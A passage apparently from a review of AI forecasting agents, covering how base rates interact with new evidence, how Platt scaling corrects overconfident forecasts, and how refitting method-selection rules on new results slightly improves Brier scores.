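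One of the agent's forecasts, on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, shows how new evidence can displace a base rate. In one run, the agent found that attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate under 1%, and lowered its forecast from 50% to 5%. It then read about the executive order that changed the name and raised the forecast to 65%. After noting that the site used old, fixed map images, it settled on 28%. The site did not make the change in time, so the 5% forecast drawn from the base rate was the closest, but the reason was the site's slow updates, not a failed renaming.

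Developers can also apply past results after the model has made its forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that applies Platt scaling to its final probability, and calls this step essential for the best performance. Murphy found no clear gain from it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benefit depends on how badly calibrated the original forecasts were. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), DeepSeek forecast whether cancer trials would be completed and gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from using the base rate, but Platt scaling improved it to 0.148.

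Such corrections need new results to stay useful. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, fitted rules for choosing between several forecasting methods, including historical frequencies, market prices and searches of stored evidence. Rules fitted once on results from 2024 had an average Brier score of 0.1867 on 16 later sets of questions. Refitting them as new results arrived improved the score to 0.1839 and gave better forecasts on 10 of the 16. Historical frequencies alone scored 0.1841, almost the same as the refitted rules and much better than the 0.2054 of a simplified multi-agent system. The better method varied with the source of the questions. On one set from October 2025, historical frequencies beat the multi-agent system on questions drawn from Wikipedia and from FRED, a database of economic statistics. The multi-agent system did slightly better on questions from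 Yahoo Finance and on those from Polymarket, where a market price was available.
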